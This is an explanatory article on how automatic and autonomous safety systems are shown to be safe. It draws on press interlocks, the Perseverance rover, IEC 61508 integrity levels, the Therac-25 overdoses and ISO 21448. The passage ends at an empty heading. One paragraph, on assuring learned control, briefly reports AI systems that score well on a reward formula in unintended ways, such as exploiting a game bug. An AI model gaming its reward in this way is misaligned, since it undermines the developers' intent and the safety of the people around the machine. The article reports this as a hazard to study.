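# From automatic to autonomous safety systems in space, robotics and medicine

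## What separates an automatic system from an autonomous one?

A safety system is equipment that prevents or limits the harm a machine can do to people, property or itself. Automatic safety systems carry out a response that their designers fixed in advance, such as opening a switch to cut the power. Autonomous systems choose their own actions to reach a goal, with no person deciding at that moment. Both kinds now operate in factories, rockets, spacecraft and hospitals. The difference matters to anyone who has to approve a safety system, because engineers cannot examine an autonomous system's choices in advance the way they can examine a fixed response.

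A mechanical power press, which stamps metal by driving a heavy slide down onto a die, has an automatic safety system. On one common design, a hinged guard closes off the space where the slide could crush a hand, and an interlock connects the guard to the clutch that sets the slide moving. The clutch must not engage unless the guard is in position, according to OSHA's *Machine Guarding eTool*, a guide from the US workplace safety agency. Guidance from Harvard adds that when someone opens the guard, the slide must stop at once or have already finished closing. The designers set both responses in advance, and no part of the press assesses whether a particular opening of the guard is dangerous.

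Perseverance, the NASA rover that landed on Mars in February 2021, can by contrast find its own way between waypoints. Signals take too long to reach Mars for anyone to steer it live, so human planners normally send it waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart, according to *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) from JPL, the NASA laboratory that runs the rover. *Machine Learning Based Path Planning for Improved Rover Navigation* (Abcouwer, Daftry and colleagues, 2020) describes how the onboard software plans a route between them. Stereo cameras supply a height map of the ground, and the software lays out candidate paths, each made of a turn on the spot and two 3-metre arcs. The standard configuration has 14 options for the turn (including no turn) and 11 curvatures for each arc, which gives 14 × 11 × 11 = 1,694 paths. The software gives each path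 a penalty score based on driving time, the tilt and roughness of the ground and the estimated penalty for the remaining journey, then sorts the paths by score.

A separate algorithm checks the paths on that list in order, starting with the best-ranked. It computes bounds on the rover's tilt, suspension angles and belly clearance at regular intervals along each path, and rejects any path that breaks a limit. The rover drives only the first metre of the best remaining path, or the first 30 degrees of a turn, then takes new pictures and starts again. NASA reports that in a boulder field called Snowdrift Peak, a straight-line route of 520 metres became 759 metres of driving. Much of the difference came from detours around rocks that the planners' orbital images did not show, so nobody on Earth could have specified those detours beforehand.

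### Competing definitions

Most engineers would call the press automatic and the rover autonomous. Saying why is harder, and the published definitions disagree.

In *A Briefing on Metrics and Risks for Autonomous Decision-Making in Aerospace Applications*, a survey from NASA's Ames Research Center, Frost, Goebel and Celaya borrow a distinction from Bruce Clough, who wrote about unmanned aircraft. He described an automatic system, such as an autopilot, as one that executes its plan exactly as programmed, and an autonomous system as one that can decide to take an action without outside influence. An article in *Air & Space Forces Magazine* gives a similar test, under which an automatic system returns the same outputs for the same inputs, and adds that an autopilot cannot fly itself around a thunderstorm.

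Both tests are hard to apply to the rover, because its planner is also a program that the computer executes exactly. Given the same height map, settings and goal, the procedure that Abcouwer and colleagues describe should return the same path every time. Writers also disagree about whether an autopilot is automatic or autonomous. *Autonomy and Metrics of Autonomy*, a paper on control systems, counts autopilots as having added to the autonomy of aircraft since 1912. An article in War on the Rocks goes further and defines autonomy as the ability to perform a task without human input, which includes airbags and anti-lock brakes. That definition would also include the press interlock, so it no longer distinguishes autonomous systems from automatic ones.

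NASA's *Autonomous Systems Taxonomy* (2018) defines autonomy as the ability to achieve goals while operating independently of external control. It distinguishes autonomy from artificial intelligence, which an autonomous system may or may not use, and from automation, which it often builds on. "Learning and adapting" is one of the 22 capabilities in the taxonomy, so a machine can be autonomous without having learned anything.

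The University of York's assurance programme comes closest to explaining the intuition about the press and the rover. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Body of Knowledge definitions* describe autonomy as the capability to make decisions free from human control. The Centre concedes that all software makes decisions in some sense, so it narrows the idea to decisions that a person might otherwise have made and that require an understanding of the situation, such as telling a person from a lamp-post. A kettle that shuts off when the water boils is automatic. The Centre expects the word "autonomous" to fit where

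- the environment is open, as on a public road, rather than closed and well understood;
- the range of options is very large, perhaps unbounded;
- there is considerable uncertainty about the situation or about what to do.

The press works in a closed environment, with a couple of possible responses and a switch whose position is in little doubt. The rover crosses ground that nobody has seen up close and considers a new set of paths every metre or so, using heights it estimates from images. These differences are matters of degree, which is probably why the autopilot gets classed as both automatic and autonomous. York also deliberately drops Clough's condition about outside influence, since other cars ought to influence a self-driving one.

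### Independence from Earth

NASA defines "autonomous" differently for space systems that carry people. Its technical requirements for human-rating, the process of certifying that a system can carry a crew safely, define "automated" as automatic rather than human control (NASA, 2023). They define "autonomous" as able to operate independently of any Earth-based system, with no communication or real-time support from mission control. By these definitions, a crew flying manually without radio contact is autonomous, while a capsule that steers itself using commands computed in Houston is automated but not autonomous.

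Even NASA's own guidance mixes the two meanings. NASA requires a crewed system to provide autonomous operation of every function whose loss would be catastrophic. The software handbook page on this requirement, *HR-39*, first explains autonomous operation as not depending on communication with Earth. It then calls for the vehicle to be able to make itself safe when the crew is absent or incapacitated. A trained crew with good manual controls could meet the first condition for many functions, but the second requires equipment that acts without the crew.

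### Sheridan's ten levels

People often avoid the argument over definitions by treating autonomy as a scale. Thomas Sheridan and his colleague Verplank proposed one in 1978 to counter the idea that a system is either automated or not, according to a later account in O'Reilly's *Modeling Human–System Interaction*. Frost and colleagues reproduce a version with the following levels.

1. The computer offers no help; the human decides and acts.
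2. It offers a complete set of alternatives.
3. It narrows them to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the human approves.
6. It allows the human a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then necessarily informs the human.
8. It acts, and informs the human only if asked.
9. It acts, and informs the human only if it decides to.
10. It decides everything and acts, ignoring the human.

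The step from level 5 to level 6 matters most for safety, because if the operator is inattentive, the machine does not act at level 5 but does at level 6. Inagaki (2018), in *自動化レベル* ("Levels of automation"), reports that he and his colleagues found an important level missing between 6 and 7, which they added as 6.5. At this level the machine announces its action as it takes it, which does fit between the timed veto of level 6 and the report after the fact of level 7.

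The scale measures how much say the human has, not how the machine chooses its action. Taken literally, it puts the press interlock at level 10, because the interlock stops the slide without anyone's approval. That is at least as high as a rover finding a path through boulders.

It also covers only one part of the work. The framework from which Frost and colleagues take the list divides a system's functions into acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying the action out, and a designer can automate each to a different degree. The ten levels apply to the selection of decisions and actions. Perseverance shows why the division is needed. Maimone, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Roving on the Edge*, list its drive modes. In one, the rover follows the path sent from Earth and ignores any terrain analysis. In a second, it assesses the terrain and stops if there is an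 obstacle in the way. In a third, it makes the same assessment and steers around the obstacle. The second mode is close to the press: an obstacle appears and the wheels stop. Only the third selects a new route, though the sensing and analysis are identical. By 11 December 2025 the third mode accounted for 75% of the distance driven, the first for 23% and the second for under 1%. (Maimone and colleagues also state that over 90% of all driving was autonomous, without saying which modes that figure includes.)

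Researchers have tried measuring autonomy along several dimensions. In *Autonomy Measures for Robots*, Huang, Messina and colleagues noted that there was no commonly accepted measure of how autonomous a robot is, and that any measure would have to cover many dimensions. Frost and colleagues recount that the US Air Force Research Laboratory tried a chart with three axes (moving, acquiring energy, self-protection) on which it could plot an ant, a toaster and a human. The chart proved inadequate for unmanned aircraft, and the laboratory moved to four axes. Shneiderman (2020) objects instead to the assumption in Sheridan's scale that more automation always means less human control. He treats the two as separate, so a designer can aim for a high level of both.

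*Coming to Terms* (Newman, 2020) rejects levels of autonomy and holds that an actor performs a task either under supervision or autonomously. That division seems too simple for a whole vehicle but reasonable for a single task. The *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025), from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, also starts from the task. It holds that tasks are automated, never the aircraft as such, and sorts the automation into four categories. Assistive automation helps the pilot perform a task. Supervised automation performs it while the pilot monitors. Alternative automation needs no monitoring while it operates, but it may not work in all conditions, and the pilot performs the task in the rest. Autonomous automation leaves the pilot no means of performing the task, so it has to behave appropriately in every possible operating condition. By analogy, the rover's route-finding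 would count only as "alternative", because people on Earth can still send it an exact path.

### Three questions for placing a system

For safety purposes the label matters less than the answers to three questions.

One test is whether *a person decides at run time*, while the action can still be changed. Nobody does with the press or during the rover's detours, although people chose the rover's waypoints and marked out zones for it to avoid. The absence of a person is therefore not enough to make a system autonomous in any useful sense.

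One difference is whether written rules fix the response to each input. For the press, an engineer can list every response on a card. The rover's software also follows written rules, but they specify a method of comparing paths, and no one can list the result for every possible patch of Mars. A reviewer can read the method and test it on samples. Some systems called "autonomous" are more like the press in this respect, including the flight termination systems that destroy a rocket that strays off course, according to rules written before launch.

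One difference is whether the decision rule was learned or can change in use. Abcouwer and colleagues tested a version of the rover's planner in which a neural network helped to rank the paths. They trained it on 9,500 simulated height maps to predict where the clearance check would fail, and it was right 95.3% of the time on 2,500 others. The network learned its rule for making those predictions from the training maps, without an engineer writing it. If engineers freeze a learned rule after training, it stays the same after testing, but a rule that keeps adapting in service may come to differ from the one they tested.

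Whether a system learned its rules is separate from whether it acts without human intervention. JPL reports that Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December 2025 and 246 metres on 10 December along waypoints that a generative AI model had chosen from orbital images. The model had learned how to choose waypoints, but engineers first ran the commands through a virtual replica of the rover and checked over 500,000 variables. In its ordinary detours, the rover follows hand-written rules without human intervention. The designers of an automatic system fix the response itself, whereas an autonomous system selects its action toward a goal, whether or not it learned how to select.

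### Hazard, risk and the safe state

In safety engineering, a *hazard* is a condition that can lead to harm, such as the press's slide being free to descend while a hand is beneath it. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy defines *risk* as the severity of the harm multiplied by its probability, so halving the number of times a hand is under the slide halves the risk, though each injury would be as bad as before. NASA also includes the uncertainty in both quantities, which matters more when a machine is new and has little history.

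A *safety function* is an action that prevents or limits a particular harm. IEC 61508, the basic standard for safety-related control equipment in all industries, defines it as a function intended to achieve or maintain a safe state in respect of a specific hazardous event (cited in Egawa and Mariani, 2022, *Functional Safety and AI technologies*). Because each function addresses a specific event, one that protects a hand under the slide may not protect anyone from a part that breaks off and flies across the room.

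A *safe state* is a condition in which the system can cause no serious harm. For the press, it is a slide at rest with the brake on. US OSHA rules require friction brakes that engage by themselves and need outside power to release, so a power cut leaves the press in its safe state. A rover can usually stop and wait for instructions, but an aircraft in flight has no equivalent safe state.

*Assurance* is confidence, justified by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. It requires more than a low calculated risk. NASA's human-rating requirements include probability targets for the loss of a crew, but they state that the calculated values are not sufficient to determine that a system is safe, because the analysis rests on assumptions.

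### Two meanings of "autonomous safety system"

The phrase "autonomous safety system" can mean a safety system that itself acts autonomously, or one that guards an autonomous machine. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report on functional safety, makes nearly the same distinction. It covers the use of AI inside a safety function and, separately, the use of non-AI safety functions to keep AI-controlled equipment safe. It also covers AI as a tool for designing safety functions. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* project entry describes a planned successor that turns the guidance into requirements and keeps the distinction. ISO/IEC separates AI from other technology, rather than autonomous systems from automatic ones, but the same reasoning applies.

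Suppose a trained network watches a robot arm's surroundings and stops the arm when it classifies a shape as a person. If it mistakes a person for a lamp-post, the arm won't stop for them. If a trained network instead plans the arm's movements, and a plain interlock cuts the power whenever a gate opens, the interlock protects anyone who comes in through the gate, however often the planner is wrong.

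The experimental rover software is in the same category as the second robot. The network only influenced the order of the candidate paths, and every path still had to pass the original hand-written clearance check. A poor ranking slows planning because the check must reject many paths before it finds a usable one. Simulations of the original planner predicted that about 20% of planning cycles in difficult terrain would exceed 275 evaluations, the point at which Abcouwer and colleagues treat the rover as having to stop and wait for a result. A mistake in the clearance check, however, could send the rover over a rock that it cannot clear.

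## How is a fixed automatic safety system shown to be safe?

Engineers take six steps to show that a fixed safety system is safe. They list the hazards, define a safety function for each, set a limit on how often that function may fail, design the equipment to guard against faults, verify it against its specification and freeze the design. The method suits a press interlock or the rover's clearance check because people chose the correct response before the machine ran, so testers can check the equipment's response against it.

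Most industries take the details from IEC 61508, which the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes. The edition in force is *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010). *Challenges of Reliability Assessment and Enhancement in Autonomous Systems* (Jenihhin, Sonza Reorda and colleagues, 2019) describes IEC 61508 as the template for many field-specific standards, including those for cars and railways. IEC 61508 does not cover medical equipment that complies with a separate series, IEC 60601.

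### From a hazard to a target

Lundteigen and Rausand's lecture slides, *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, give a simple example of a storage tank filled by an ordinary control system. If that system goes wrong, for instance because a control valve opens when it shouldn't, the tank could overflow. The owner therefore installs a separate safety system with its own level sensor, a logic unit that compares the reading with a limit, and a shutdown valve.

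The hazard is liquid rising above a safe height. The safety function is to close the shutdown valve when the level reaches the limit, and the safe state is a closed inlet. Engineers can also use something simpler for part of the job, such as a wall around the tank to contain a spill, and then require less of the electronics.

The target depends on how often the tank will need protecting and how often the owner will accept an overflow. Suppose the filling controls would overfill the tank once every ten years on average, and the owner will accept one overflow in 2,000 years. The safety function may then fail on at most one demand in 200, a probability of 5 × 10⁻³. The figure of 2,000 years is a judgement about tolerable risk. IEC 61508 offers example methods for making that judgement, but IEC leaves the choice of target to the people who know the application.

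### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 sorts targets into four safety integrity levels (SILs), with SIL 4 the most demanding. It uses two scales for these targets because some safety functions act rarely and others act all the time. *Control systems*, from the UK's workplace safety regulator, HSE, puts the dividing line at one demand a year. The tank's shutdown valve acts about once a decade, so the relevant measure is the probability that it fails when needed. A worker may open the guard on a power press many times a day, so a dangerous failure can injure someone almost immediately, and the relevant measure is the rate of dangerous failures per hour.

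| Level | Low demand: average probability of a dangerous failure on demand | High or continuous demand: average dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Each band includes its lower limit but not its upper limit. The tank's target of 5 × 10⁻³ falls in SIL 2.

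The two scales are easy to confuse. Green Hills Software's *IEC 61508 FAQ Frequently Asked Questions*, a vendor page, prints the on-demand bands under the heading "per hour". The error matters because a system with 10⁻⁴ dangerous failures per hour would fail nearly once a year.

The table stops at 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹ because IEC does not allow a lower target for a single system. It accepts that simple equipment may do better, but considers these limits the best that relatively complex equipment, such as a programmable controller, can currently achieve.

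### Random failures and design faults

The ILO Encyclopaedia distinguishes between random hardware failures in safety equipment, caused by wear and tear, and systematic faults, which are errors in the specification or design. A systematic fault makes a system fail under some particular combination of inputs, environmental conditions or operator entries.

A sticking valve is a random failure, and engineers can estimate its rate by counting how many valves of that type stick each year. Specifying a limit of 12 metres for a tank that is 10 metres high is a systematic fault. The safety system will then fail on every demand, however good its parts are, and valve failure records would not reveal the problem.

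According to the IEC standard, engineers cannot in general quantify the probability of systematic failures. The standard instead prescribes ways to avoid and control design faults, based on industrial experience and judgement. A developer who meets all its requirements may claim that the safety function achieves its target.

I think this is the weakest joint in the argument.

A SIL 3 rating for software is based on how carefully people developed it, whereas the same rating for a valve can be based on a measured failure rate.

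### One channel or two

The calculation for random failures focuses on dangerous failures that go unnoticed. For example, a shutdown valve that has seized open looks normal until a test or an emergency. Suppose one channel, a complete chain of sensor, logic unit and valve, has a rate λ of 10⁻⁶ undetected dangerous failures per hour, or about one every 114 years. If the owner tests it once a year, the test interval τ is 8,760 hours.

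Straight after a successful test, the probability that the channel has failed is close to zero. It then climbs steadily, reaching about λτ just before the next test. The average is half of that:

λτ/2 = 10⁻⁶ × 8,760 / 2 ≈ 4.4 × 10⁻³

The result is in the SIL 2 band and just meets the tank's target of 5 × 10⁻³. It means the channel is out of action for an average of 38 hours a year without anyone knowing. More frequent testing would help, but the owner would have to test a single channel at least every 83 days to get it into the SIL 3 band.

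The usual alternative is to add a second channel, so that either one can shut off the inlet. If the two fail independently, the average probability that both have failed is (λτ)²/3. The divisor is 3 because the probability now grows with the square of the time since the last test. Lundteigen and Rausand get 2.56 × 10⁻⁵ for this case, which would be low enough for SIL 4.

Real channels are not fully independent. One technician may miscalibrate both sensors, or dirt may block a pipe that both of them share. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, set out the most widely used correction, which assumes that a fraction β of each channel's failures disables every channel at once. For two channels the formula becomes

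[(1 − β)λτ]²/3 + βλτ/2

With β at 5%, independent failures contribute 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ and shared ones 2.19 × 10⁻⁴, for a total of about 2.4 × 10⁻⁴. This puts the pair in the SIL 3 band, one level below where it would be if the channels were independent. Shared causes account for 90% of the total, so a third identical channel would barely improve it.

The value of β therefore matters more than almost anything else in the calculation, and 5% may be optimistic. In *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) reviewed some 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations and suggested values of 11% to 20%, depending on the type of equipment. An industry handbook had given 5% to 7%. The IEC 61508 checklist for estimating β gives at most 10% for sensors and valves, which is lower than all of the new values. The installations differed a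 great deal, and some had no shared failures in certain equipment groups. With β at 15%, the result for the two-channel tank system is 6.8 × 10⁻⁴, nearly three times the figure at 5% but still within SIL 3. Above about 22%, the system drops to SIL 2.

Designers can lower β by separating the channels physically or by building them from different hardware and software. Two channels that run the same program share all of its faults. Some industries avoid such diversity, though, because it adds complexity and gives maintenance staff more ways to make an error.

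A safety integrity level (SIL) also requires more than a low enough calculated probability of failure. A SIL 3 claim requires the controls on design faults specified for that level and a minimum amount of redundancy.

### Verification and the frozen design

Engineers verify the work at each stage against the requirements set earlier, then validate the finished system. For the tank, they can raise the level past the limit and watch the valve, disconnect the sensor, or cut the power. The number of tests is manageable because the system has few intended responses.

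A test of this kind cannot find a mistake in the specification. *Control*, a chapter of What Went Wrong?, describes a low-pressure alarm on a water supply for firefighting. Someone isolated the supply by mistake, but the water trapped in the line stayed under pressure, so the alarm did not sound. The alarm worked as specified, but the designers had specified a measurement of pressure when they wanted to know whether water was available.

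Errors like this seem to be common. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* reports the British regulator's analysis of 34 control system incidents by primary cause:

- inadequate specification, 44%;
- changes after commissioning, 20%;
- design and implementation, 15%;
- operation and maintenance, 15%;
- installation and commissioning, 6%.

Testing against the specification mainly catches errors in design, implementation and installation, which together caused 21% of the incidents. The sample is small and the analysis dates from 1995. However, HSE's *Out of control* (2003) reprinted it unchanged and judged that its findings still applied.

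The 20% for later changes is why engineers freeze the design. Test evidence applies only to the version tested, and an apparently harmless change to the logic or the level limit can invalidate it. Engineers can still change a frozen design, but they have to go back through the affected parts of the safety argument when they do. IEC 61508 has a separate lifecycle phase for modifications, and its third edition adds requirements for regression testing, in which engineers repeat earlier tests after a change to check that everything still works.

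That third edition is not out yet. IEC closed the final vote on 13 November 2026, but a catalogue entry that shows the result still lists the edition as in development. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The draft that IEC circulated in 2025 also introduces minimum levels of independence for the people who verify, validate and assess a system. It clarifies how the standard applies to artificial intelligence by dividing software into technology classes. The standard applies directly to class I, but to class II only together with extra requirements from a separate specification.

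### The Therac-25 accidents

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave massive overdoses to six patients, some of whom died. The standard account is *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993). According to Leveson's *Medical Devices*, nobody officially investigated the accidents, so information about how AECL developed the software is incomplete.

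For electron therapy, the machine used a weak beam, which magnets spread over the treatment area. For X-ray therapy, it used a beam about 100 times stronger, aimed at a metal target that turned it into X-rays. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each treatment. The main hazard was that the strong beam could reach a patient while the turntable was in the wrong position.

An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks against this. AECL left them out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead.

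The software had at least two dangerous faults. One was a race condition, an error that appears only when events happen in a particular order or at a particular speed. At a hospital in Tyler, Texas, in March 1986, an operator typed the code for X-rays by mistake, moved the cursor back and changed it to electrons. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the program could miss a correction made during that time. Part of the system then used the old entry and part used the new one. The machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54", and the operator, who was used to minor faults, pressed the key to proceed. The prescribed dose was 180 rads, and later estimates put the actual dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads.

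The other fault involved a counter that the program increased by one on each pass through a set-up routine. The program checked the turntable's position only if the counter was not zero. The counter occupied a single byte, which can hold 256 values, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass. If the operator pressed "set" at that moment, the program skipped the check. Leveson and Turner connect this fault with the last overdose, at Yakima, Washington, in January 1987.

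The Therac-20 provides a nearly controlled comparison with the Therac-25. After the Tyler accidents, a physicist in Chicago found the same editing fault in the Therac-20's software. On that machine the fault had blown fuses, because the hardware protection stopped the beam, and no patient had received an overdose from it.

These Therac-25 overdoses could happen without any part breaking. The computer carried out its instructions correctly, so more reliable components would not have prevented them. Safety engineers distinguish component reliability from system safety for this kind of reason. AECL's 1983 safety analysis considered failures of the computer hardware but excluded software errors. It put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹, a figure for which Leveson and Turner found no justification.

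AECL's response to the early reports left patients exposed to the faults for longer. After an overdose at Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, its engineers could not reproduce the problem. They suspected a switch that reported the turntable's position, modified the machines and claimed to have made them at least five orders of magnitude safer. In December, a patient at Yakima developed parallel stripes of reddened skin after treatment on a modified machine. AECL replied that neither the machine nor an operator error could have caused the injury. Leveson and Turner report that nobody acknowledged this malfunction until later accidents had been understood. The hospital physicist at Tyler, working with the operator, finally reproduced the editing fault. AECL's eventual corrections included independent hardware protection.

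The Therac-25 accidents were unusual in that they involved coding errors. Leveson and Turner note that most computer-related accidents have instead involved errors in the software's requirements, such as omissions, which fits the British figures on specification. Hardware backups have not returned everywhere, and Leveson observes in *The Therac-25*, a retrospective 30 years after the accidents, that software often controls those that remain.

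### Six assumptions behind the argument

The argument that a fixed safety system is safe depends on six assumptions. They are reasonable for a storage tank, but someone still has to check them.

1. *The specification is complete.* The designers have identified every serious hazard and chosen a correct response to each. The silent water alarm passed its tests and still failed this condition.
2. *The environment is known.* Failure rates and test results apply to the conditions that engineers expected. A rate measured for level sensors in clean water says little about the same sensors in a liquid that clogs them.
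3. *A safe state is available.* Closing the inlet protects the tank, and switching off the beam would have protected the Therac-25's patients. A safety function that only knows how to stop is of little use where stopping is itself dangerous.
4. *Testing can represent the system's behaviour.* A manageable number of tests has to cover what the system will do in service. Fixed software can violate this too, as a fault that needs a keypress on one pass in 256 could easily survive months of testing.
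5. *The design stays frozen.* The equipment in service is the equipment that engineers assessed. The surroundings count as well, since the editing fault was far less dangerous in the Therac-20 than in a machine without the same interlocks.
6. *A competent person provides backup.* Someone carries out the yearly test, understands the alarms and can intervene. At Tyler the intercom was broken and the video monitor unplugged on the day of the March overdose, so the operator could not see or hear the patient's distress before pressing the key to proceed.

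## Which parts of that argument fail when the machine decides for itself?

Which of the six assumptions fail depends on how the machine makes decisions. A *planner* searches possible actions using rules that engineers wrote, as Perseverance's navigation software does. *Learned perception* is a trained model that turns sensor data into a description of the surroundings, such as "person, two metres ahead". *Learned control* is a trained model whose output is the action itself, such as a steering angle. Many machines combine these, for example by feeding a trained network's output to a hand-written planner.

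| Assumption | Planner with written rules | Learned perception | Learned control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete specification | Holds in part | Fails | Fails |
| Known environment | Holds in a restricted setting | Holds in a restricted setting, less securely | Holds in a restricted setting, less securely |
| Available safe state | Depends on the machine | Depends on the machine | Depends on the machine |
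| Representative testing | Weakens | Fails in open settings | Fails in open settings |
| Frozen design | Holds | Holds if training stops before use | Holds if training stops before use |
| Competent human backup | Weakens | Weakens | Weakens |

### Specifying a person

The tank's safety function can be specified in one line: close the valve when the level reaches the limit. A robot that must stop for people needs a specification such as "stop when a person is within two metres", which requires a definition of a person. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, ask how to specify the recognition of a pedestrian. A definition based on an upright figure with two moving legs leaves out wheelchair users and anyone crouching. There is evidence that rules can capture such categories only in part and that people also need examples. This is one reason developers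 train a model instead of programming one.

The training examples are a poor replacement for the specification. The rule "Close the valve at 9 metres or above" defines the correct response to every possible reading, including untested ones, while a million labelled photographs define it only for those photographs. They may not represent the scenes that the machine will encounter, and dangerous scenes tend to be rare. Training does not count as verification either, because it fits the model to those same examples.

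Salay and Czarnecki estimated how much of the usual evidence this removes. They weighted each software method in ISO 26262, the car industry's version of IEC 61508, by how strongly the standard recommends it. If there is no specification but engineers can understand the software, about half of the verification methods and half of the testing methods still apply. If there is a specification but nobody can interpret the software, 97% of the testing methods still apply, but only 26% of the verification methods do. A neural network that recognises pedestrians usually has both problems. They give no figure for that combination, which is presumably worse than either problem alone.

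Learned control has something closer to a specification, because developers often train it with a formula that scores the results of its actions. *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Alves, Bhatt and colleagues, 2018), a study for NASA by Honeywell and the research institute SRI, reviews ways this formula can be wrong. If it rewards finishing a task but ignores the surroundings, the system isn't trained to avoid damaging them. The system can also learn to score well in a way the developers didn't intend, as when a game-playing program exploits a bug in the game. In both cases, the system can be hazardous even though it learned exactly what the formula rewarded.

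Much more of the classical argument holds for planners. The limits on the rover's tilt and belly clearance are a specification that a reviewer can read and challenge. But a planner can run out of time, which the tank's logic unit cannot. *On the Reliability of AI Planning Software in Real-Time Applications* (Chen, Bastani and Tsao, 1995) defines the reliability of such a system as the probability that it plans and carries out a response before the deadline, and points out that it can miss the deadline even after programmers have removed every bug, because of how planning programs work. The rover can usually stop and wait for its planner, but a car on a motorway cannot.

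### Harm without a fault

Classical safety analysis mostly looks for faults inside the equipment, such as a stuck valve or a coding error. *Challenges in applying the ISO 26262 for driver assistance systems*, by Spanfelner, Richter and colleagues at the testing company TÜV SÜD and the supplier Bosch, argued that cars were acquiring functions that could cause equally serious harm with nothing broken. Anti-lock brakes rely on a physical model of the car that is complete enough for engineers to write a full specification. A system that brakes for obstacles also has to interpret what other road users are doing and predict what they will do next. Its predictions rely on assumptions that will sometimes be false, but without those assumptions it could not act in time. Spanfelner and colleagues considered this weakness fundamental and did not expect better sensors or faster computers to remove it.

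Their example is an airbag that was the subject of a court case. An airbag's sensors cannot measure "an accident", so its designers chose acceleration as a stand-in and set a threshold. Other events can produce the same acceleration and inflate the airbag, even though every component meets its specification.

ISO 26262 deals with failures, so it offers little help here. According to the *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), this gap became clear during the standard's revision between 2016 and 2018, and a separate group took it on. That group's work led to ISO 21448, whose current edition is ISO's *Road vehicles* (2022). It defines the *safety of the intended functionality* as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by functional insufficiencies. The insufficiency may lie in the specification of what the whole vehicle should do, as it would if designers specified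 that a car should brake for pedestrians and cyclists but left out horses. It may also lie in the specification or performance of the electronics, as with a camera that cannot pick out a dark coat at dusk.

The idea applies beyond cars. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, notes that robots can injure people or damage equipment even when they carry out their motions correctly.

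Component failure rates don't measure this kind of harm, so engineers have to search for dangerous situations, and they will not find all of them. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* notes that ISO 21448 explicitly allows for unknown situations that no training data cover and offers a method for reducing their number and effect. This is a large departure from a method that starts from a complete list of hazards. Salay and Czarnecki, writing while the standard was still in development, noted that it addressed hazard analysis and vehicle testing but set no requirements for how to develop the software.

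ISO excludes functions with well-established and trusted methods of verification, such as stability control and airbags. In 2012 the airbag was an example of harm without a fault, but it now counts as a settled technology. Long experience with airbags probably explains the change better than any improvement in how well acceleration indicates an accident. Which functions count as settled may change again, because ISO has listed the standard for revision since October 2025.

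### Surroundings that nobody can list

In an open environment, safety depends on assumptions that engineers may not notice they are making. Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, consider a mobile robot in an open work yard. To swerve around someone safely, the robot has to estimate their speed and direction and allow for anything hidden from view. If the engineers never thought of bicycles, the swerve may be wrong for a cyclist even though the software meets its specification. Detecting workers with an infrared camera assumes that their heat shows through their clothing, so the site operator might have to restrict what workers wear.

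Any fixed system can meet conditions that its designers did not expect, but a trained model can also become less accurate without any drop in its stated confidence. Alves and colleagues cite an experiment in which changing a single pixel made image classifiers misclassify 73.8% of the images tested, with an average confidence of 98.7%. The result shows that high confidence is weak evidence of a correct answer. It can't be used to predict how often a robot will misread an ordinary scene, because an algorithm chose the pixels to cause errors.

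Newer models still have the problem. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) reviews robots run by large models that combine vision with language. In unfamiliar conditions, these models still report things that are not there, locate objects poorly and give unreliable estimates of their own uncertainty. The review also notes that training rewards good average performance, whereas serious accidents come from rare worst cases.

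Alves and colleagues expect both hand-written rules and trained models to cope badly with circumstances that nobody foresaw. They note that a program trained on emergency procedures learns only the emergencies in its training data.

### Machines that cannot simply stop

Cutting the power does not make every machine safe, because some walking robots fall over and an aircraft has to keep flying. Until now, aircraft designers have relied on the pilot to take over. An autopilot disconnects when it detects conditions beyond its certified ability, such as sensors that contradict each other.

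An aircraft whose automation replaces one of the two pilots may not have that option, because the remaining pilot could be fighting a fire in the cockpit. Alves and colleagues conclude that such automation must never give up, and illustrate what this would involve with two accidents. On Air France flight 447 in 2009, ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. Software could follow the recommended response, which was to hold pitch and thrust constant, but nobody could certify it as safe, because there is no safe way to fly at that altitude without airspeed data. On United flight 232 in 1989, the crew lost all hydraulic power and steered by varying the thrust of the engines. Adaptive software might manage that too, but it would have no prospect of certification either.

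They suggest relaxing the certification requirements for such emergencies. But manufacturers might use the relaxed rules for difficult cases that should meet the full requirements. The software might also enter its emergency mode when nothing is wrong.

On the ground, a machine can often stop, but stopping has drawbacks. Adler and Klaes contrast a mobile robot's emergency stop, which ignores the circumstances, with a manoeuvre that takes them into account. The stop is much easier to verify, but it interrupts work more often than necessary and can be hazardous at the wrong moment. If a manoeuvre replaces the stop, the safety function has to perceive and predict, so the problems of specifying a person and listing the surroundings reappear inside the protective equipment.

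### How much testing would be enough?

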